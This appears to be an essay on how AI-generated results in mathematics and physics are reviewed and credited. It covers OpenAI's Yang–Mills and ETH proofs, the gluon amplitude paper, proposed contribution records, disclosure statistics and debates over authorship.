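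The outcome suggests that OpenAI's model had constructed the right object but that the formal theorem described it too loosely. Many of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems had a worse version of this fault. They correctly solved questions Erdős had not meant to ask, and there was no better theorem to recover from them.

Antipov reports that the confirmed result leaves the mass gap open and also does not establish that the theory is unique when the volume of space becomes infinite. Different ways of enlarging the volume might therefore lead to different theories.

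The committee used OpenAI's own model, Astra, to study the code, and acknowledged that its members still did not fully understand the proof. Using Astra could not have affected whether the proof passed Lean's check, but it could have affected the committee's review of the definitions. A physicist who trusted a wrong explanation of a definition might approve a theorem that meant something else. The committee's own tests reduce that risk, provided that the members understood the tests they had written.

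The incomplete understanding matters more for judging whether the model contributed new ideas than for judging whether the result was correct. The committee could confirm the result without following the whole argument, but identifying the new ideas in an argument requires understanding it.

### The missing credit

Douglas and colleagues also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests" was not properly credited. Their statement does not name that work, but an obvious candidate is a series of papers by Tadeusz Bałaban, who used the same grid approach in the 1980s. Bałaban proved that certain quantities stay under control as the grid spacing shrinks, but did not construct the limits of the averages that define the theory. If OpenAI's proof builds on those papers, much of its machinery is forty years old and the new ideas are probably in the later steps. This is a guess based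 on the shared approach, and the committee may have had other work in mind.

Mathematicians had already made similar complaints about the unit-distance and sphere-packing papers. This finding is harder to dismiss as a grievance because it comes from a committee whose chair OpenAI itself had approached. But it would be more useful if it included names and theorem numbers, so that readers could compare the two arguments and credit the earlier authors.

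### Whether to hold a proof back

The committee's main argument for withholding the proof is that its check found two problems: the formal theorem did not establish the announced result, and the manuscript gave inadequate credit. Readers would have received both flaws if OpenAI had published everything on 26 October. Douglas and colleagues conclude that a group like theirs should hold material for a short, fixed period and release it with an account of what it establishes. They note that the preprint server arXiv holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

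Many researchers were annoyed. Scientists interviewed by The Verge wanted the whole community to focus on checking the results, and asked why OpenAI had added a barrier by picking experts to control the process, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026). The secrecy also affected rivals Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, who were working on Yang–Mills with AI and had posted unfinished work online. According to OpenAI's timeline, its result came before that posting, but while the proof was secret, outsiders could not check what OpenAI had or how it differed from the rival work.

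An arXiv moderator's delay is different because it normally comes before anyone has heard of the paper, whereas OpenAI had already announced its result and was getting the attention. Delaying the announcement as well would have been fairer. If OpenAI was worried about priority, it could have posted an encrypted copy of the proof to establish the date without revealing the contents, as the First Proof mathematicians did with their answers.

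On 25 November the committee still favoured a short hold before release, but agreed not to impose one, having decided that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It wants physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably through a professional society, and until they do, it will release material without delay. That day it published all the remaining OpenAI material as received, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. Readers who check these labels get most of the benefit of a hold.

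### The Exponential Time Hypothesis in the open

Computer scientists could examine the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from the first day. The hypothesis concerns problems such as 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better algorithms reduce this to cⁿ for a smaller c, and the hypothesis was that c could not be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

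Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are leading the examination of OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams.

Because the files were public, other people could examine them too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated the input size at which the new algorithm starts to do better than trying every assignment, which OpenAI's paper had left out. The version that achieves the paper's main bound needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer will ever hold an input that large, so the algorithm will never help in practice, but the refutation still removes the basis for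 many proofs that other problems are hard.

Szeider also compared the Lean theorem with the paper. The theorem's bound is weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Gross's committee looked for this kind of mismatch in private, whereas here anyone could find it and see that it was harmless.

Open release may not work as well for Yang–Mills, because very few people can tell whether a page of definitions describes a quantum gauge theory, whereas many computer scientists can read a formal statement about running times. Public files also don't guarantee a quick verdict. As of 7 November, specialists had not given a verdict on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). The Yang–Mills committee confirmed the proof it was reviewing within days of that date.

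### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

OpenAI picked all nine mathematicians who assessed the unit-distance proof. For Yang–Mills, it picked only Gross, who picked the other committee members. That is somewhat more independent, but OpenAI's choice of Gross still influences who else is picked. 4gravitons thinks OpenAI approached Gross to get approval from someone many physicists regard as a pillar of their field, although he is not known for this kind of mathematics.

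The committee's conduct is better evidence of its independence than the way OpenAI chose the chair. The committee publicly criticised the formal theorem and how credit was assigned, then released the remaining files with their known problems listed. In a separate case, Impagliazzo and Paturi are judging a refutation of their own hypothesis, and any bias this gives them would more likely make them too strict than too lenient.

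Money could also bias reviewers, since a fee from the company would give them a reason to want more reviewing work. OpenAI has also made a gift to the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics and theoretical physics. Support through a foundation is a weaker tie than a fee, but small fields have few funders, so many qualified reviewers will have some connection to that support. It may be impossible to find reviewers with no ties, but disclosing any fees and grants alongside the verdict would at least let readers weigh them.

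Companies can also cite experts who disagree with them. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from an advisory group on mathematics and AI. That group had begun its advice by telling AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

### Hundreds of results at once

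The release that prompted this objection was far too large for a committee to handle. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups, after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable answer to about 9% of the problems. OpenAI had given no such figure for its ten results in August.

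Some of these results were major. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for one proof. *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the other papers, and describes fears that such releases will overwhelm peer review.

The Yang–Mills committee confirmed one proof about 17 days after OpenAI's announcement. At that pace, a single committee would need roughly 372 × 17 = 6,324 days, or more than 17 years, to check the October groups. Finishing within a year would take 18 committees of five, or 90 experts. This overstates the total, since most of the results are surely easier to check than Yang–Mills. But the papers cover many fields, and a specialist in one usually can't check the sources of a proof in another.

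Even Gross's committee has a backlog. When it published its fourth statement, it had not yet assessed OpenAI's remaining material. It had also received several submissions from other people working on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and could not promise to review them all.

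## Recording and assigning credit

Experts could check the credit for hundreds of AI papers much faster if every paper came with a record of who did what. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) came with part of such a record. The paper gives a formula for a particle interaction that many physicists expected never to occur. Physicists chose the problem and worked out small cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the general formula, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists checked the result.

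### The gluon formula

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. To find the probability that a group of them will interact, physicists calculate a quantity called an amplitude. They often calculate it at "tree level", which means leaving out every diagram that contains a loop. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how its spin is oriented. According to a standard argument, the tree-level amplitude is zero when exactly one of n gluons has negative helicity:

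1. Each gluon contributes one polarization vector, and every term in the amplitude pairs these n vectors with one another or with momenta.
2. For ordinary momenta, physicists can choose the vectors so that the product of any two is zero.
3. A term contains at most n − 2 momenta, so at least two vectors have to pair with each other, which makes the term zero.

The choice in step 2 involves dividing by quantities that become zero when the momenta line up in a way the paper calls "half-collinear". The argument then fails, and the amplitude can be nonzero. Momenta can line up this way in "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space, but not in ordinary spacetime.

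The physicists worked out the half-collinear amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. For four gluons, leaving out some standard factors, the amplitude is

A = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of two of the gluons, so A can only be 1, 0 or −1. The five-gluon formula has eight terms and the six-gluon formula has 32. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. The formula covers a special region in which the negative-helicity gluon decays into all the others. The internal model then reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

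### Which step was conceptual

The framing, that these amplitudes are nonzero in the half-collinear case, is the step that best fits the definition of a conceptual contribution, and it seems to have come from people. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara already doubted that the amplitudes had to be zero, and that Guevara had derived a very complicated expression for them that the group could not simplify.

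Other papers have since used the framing. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) applies it to gravity, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) cites it as an exception to the rule that such amplitudes vanish. The framing also had precedents. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero only for aligned momenta, and Guevara and colleagues cite a related remark by Edward Witten.

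Physicists describe the model's contribution differently. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, calls the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". Strominger says his group might have found the trick the next day or never. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study had long felt computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas, which makes the model's step sound more like skilled but routine work. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks dialogue between physicists and language models can produce fundamentally new knowledge. Arkani-Hamed is mostly talking about finding the formula, and Craig about the whole collaboration, so they may not disagree much. OpenAI published both comments with its announcement and presumably chose them.

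The formula could still lead to a new concept. Arkani-Hamed notes that simple formulas often point physicists towards deeper structures. "Entanglement by path identity" became a concept only after physicists had studied what a search program found. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls the gluon result genuinely new and asks how far the method generalizes.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't say who thought of restricting the problem to the decay region, where the answer becomes simple. If GPT-5.2 Pro suggested it, the model also contributed to the framing.

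### A contribution record

A record with a separate line for each kind of work would expose such gaps. This one uses the accounts from OpenAI and Harvard:

| Line | Who did it for the gluon paper | Evidence that would support the line |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Physicists | Notes or emails from before anyone used a model |
| Framing | Physicists for the half-collinear case, unclear for the decay region | Dated drafts and the first prompt |
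| Key idea | GPT-5.2 Pro, which guessed the formula | The full conversation and the number of attempts |
| Proof or experiment | An internal OpenAI model | Logs, the model's version and the number of runs |
| Checking | Physicists | Written calculations with the checkers' names |
| Literature search | Not stated | Search queries and a list of the papers opened |
| Writing | Physicists | The manuscript's version history |

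Drafts and prompts are most useful together, because a draft written before the first prompt shows what people already knew, and the prompt shows how much of that they gave the model. For the gluon paper, the prompts would probably settle who chose the decay region.

Logs don't record what a model learned in training, so readers also need its exact version and training cutoff. The published accounts of the gluon proof are vague about the version. The paper credits "a new internal OpenAI model", while the announcement credits a "scaffolded" GPT-5.2, meaning one run inside a program that managed its work.

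The number of attempts affects who deserves credit for the key idea. A person who recognises the one suggestion that will work among fifty wrong ones has supplied part of the idea. This matters less for the gluon formula, because anyone can test a guess against the cases the physicists had worked out by hand.

Reports that include only successes don't show how reliable a model is. Suppose a laboratory gives its model 40 problems and the model has a 5% chance of solving each one. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the laboratory announces only one success, readers can't tell whether the model solves 5% of such problems or nearly all of them.

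Failed attempts can also help in judging a single result. According to the Harvard Gazette, the physicists had given their complicated expression to ChatGPT the previous spring, and Strominger says "it just fumbled". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this. The failure is some evidence that the answer was not obvious from the expression, and that the later model did something the earlier one could not.

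### Templates and journal rules

Several published templates cover parts of this record. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks mathematicians to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. It also asks them to actively look for the sources of an AI-assisted result and to say openly when they can't find them.

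In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University advises mathematicians to state which models they used, which theorems or lemmas each one worked on, and whether it was used for exploration, proof or review. De Bie also advises them to disclose money from AI companies and early access to models, and to say so if they used no AI.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China prefers to list AI use by function, such as literature retrieval, counterexample search, proof repair or drafting. Guo would normally leave product names out of the public statement because they advertise the product, and would keep technical details in a separate record when necessary. De Bie's version is more useful for judging whether an idea was new to the model, because readers need a model's name to look up its training cutoff. Guo's separate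 record would be just as useful if readers could see it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, recommends describing the roles of contributors who don't qualify as authors, preferably with the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles. The list is too coarse for recording conceptual contributions. Its "conceptualization" role covers both ideas and the formulation of research goals, so the physicists' choice of problem and GPT-5.2 Pro's guess could both be recorded under it.

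De Bie reports that Springer will require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of 2026. In *On AI Disclosures*, William Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed AI disclosures. He begins the essay with an example, which lists four uses of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography, and states that all of the writing is human.

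### How many papers disclose AI use

The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

De Bie read all 152 new preprints in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, from one week in mid-September. He found these statements:

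| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If a paper had no statement, either nobody had used AI or nobody had mentioned it. The true share of papers that used AI for the mathematics was therefore between 35% and 91%, which is a good reason to ask for explicit statements of no use. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement. One said that an AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. A statement that read only "AI assisted this work" would leave out this new connection.

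Rules alone may not get many more researchers to disclose AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on this. The Scientist reports that most papers with suspected AI use did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy. These figures concern writing tools, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones for mathematics. But they suggest that many researchers don't disclose AI use when nobody checks and admitting it might harm their reputation.

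### Who may be an author

The Leiden Declaration reserves authorship for people on the grounds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result", and a model trained on thousands of papers does depend on the people who wrote them. The rule is hardest to apply to a proof that no living person devised, because someone would have to be named as the author of an idea they did not have. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, reports in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that several mathematicians refused to sign it for roughly this reason. He replies that the rule is a political choice about mathematics and does not follow from the concept of an author.

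Human authorship may not protect earlier contributors' credit for long. An essay also called *The Leiden Declaration* points out that mathematicians usually cite only the work they use directly. If an AI proof relies on a human theorem and later papers cite only the AI proof, those papers leave the human theorem uncited even though everyone has followed normal citation practice.

OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company. It wrote in August that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck also defends the company byline, on the grounds that the unit-distance proof was an achievement of the whole company and that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the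 process. A company byline is fair to the engineers who built the model, but it leaves no named person to answer questions. ACM's journals would reject it, because ACM requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not permit collective authorship. The gluon paper avoided part of this problem by listing four physicists and "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI".

Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine. This helpfully identifies the system that produced the argument, which a company's name does not. But "Claude" covers many versions, and readers can't tell from the name alone who chose the problem or wrote the prompt. Credit for work with Claude also varies. The elliptic-curve leaderboard lists Claude with two people. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann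 hypothesis in November as his own work with Claude.

Guo proposes judging how much credit people deserve for a paper by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The remaining contributions might include the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Because the same deduction would apply to every paper, nobody would gain by hiding AI use, and journals would not need unreliable AI detectors.

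Under Guo's rule, the credit for a result depends on when it is judged, because the tools keep improving. ChatGPT could not simplify the gluon expressions in spring 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro could by early 2026. A physicist who found the formula by hand would have received full credit in spring 2025 and none in early 2026. The rule therefore needs a fixed date for the tools. It also needs a test in which the model has had no access to the paper.

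### Credit and responsibility

Following advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics, most publishers exclude AI authors because a model cannot take responsibility for errors. This is a good reason to require a responsible person, but it doesn't establish who had the idea. A newspaper editor, for example, can take responsibility for a mistake in an article that somebody else wrote.

In August, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its ten results but credited the arguments to its system. One of the people who wrote the Leiden Declaration told Harris that taking "all responsibility and no credit" was clever and extremely political. A reader of Harris's blog argued that whoever takes the credit for a publication should also take the blame. That principle gives people a strong reason to check their work. But if it also determined who gets credit for an idea, people would have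 to claim ideas that came from a model.

A journal could use the byline to name the people who answer for the paper and a contribution record to show who did what. For the gluon paper, the physicists and Weil would answer for any error in the formula, while the record would credit GPT-5.2 Pro with guessing it. ACM requires each author to make a substantial intellectual contribution, so it would have to relax that rule and, for a proof generated entirely by AI, accept checking and explaining the argument as a sufficient contribution.

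The people named as a paper's authors should be responsible for its references as well as its proof. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations. OpenAI's August statement promised only correctness, so it did not cover the complaints about uncited papers.

### What mathematicians want credit for

On 11 September 2026, shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it nearly always required new insights, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. The medallists object that AI companies often announce solutions too quickly to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They don't ask for a ban, and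 they accept that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the meaning of mathematical understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects that groups of mathematicians will have to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

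András Juhász of Oxford emphasizes public knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagines cancer researchers turning down a quick cure from AI because they value the long process of experimentation. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, anyone who wants to keep AI away from them should explain how the public would benefit. This is a strong reply to people who want to reserve problems for humans, but the medallists had not proposed that. Juhász's goal is also a reason to isolate the new ideas in a proof, because a proof nobody has explained adds less to public knowledge than one people can teach and use.

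Juhász does not excuse failures of attribution, but he says mathematicians take one another's ideas more often than they admit, sometimes without realising it. Someone can forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover an idea from it. He compares this to a model that has trained on the conversation.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, which would make credit less important to a career. A department that hired this way could judge a candidate's understanding directly, without working out which parts of a paper came from a model. That would remove one reason to hide AI use, but companies would still have a commercial reason to overstate what their models contributed.
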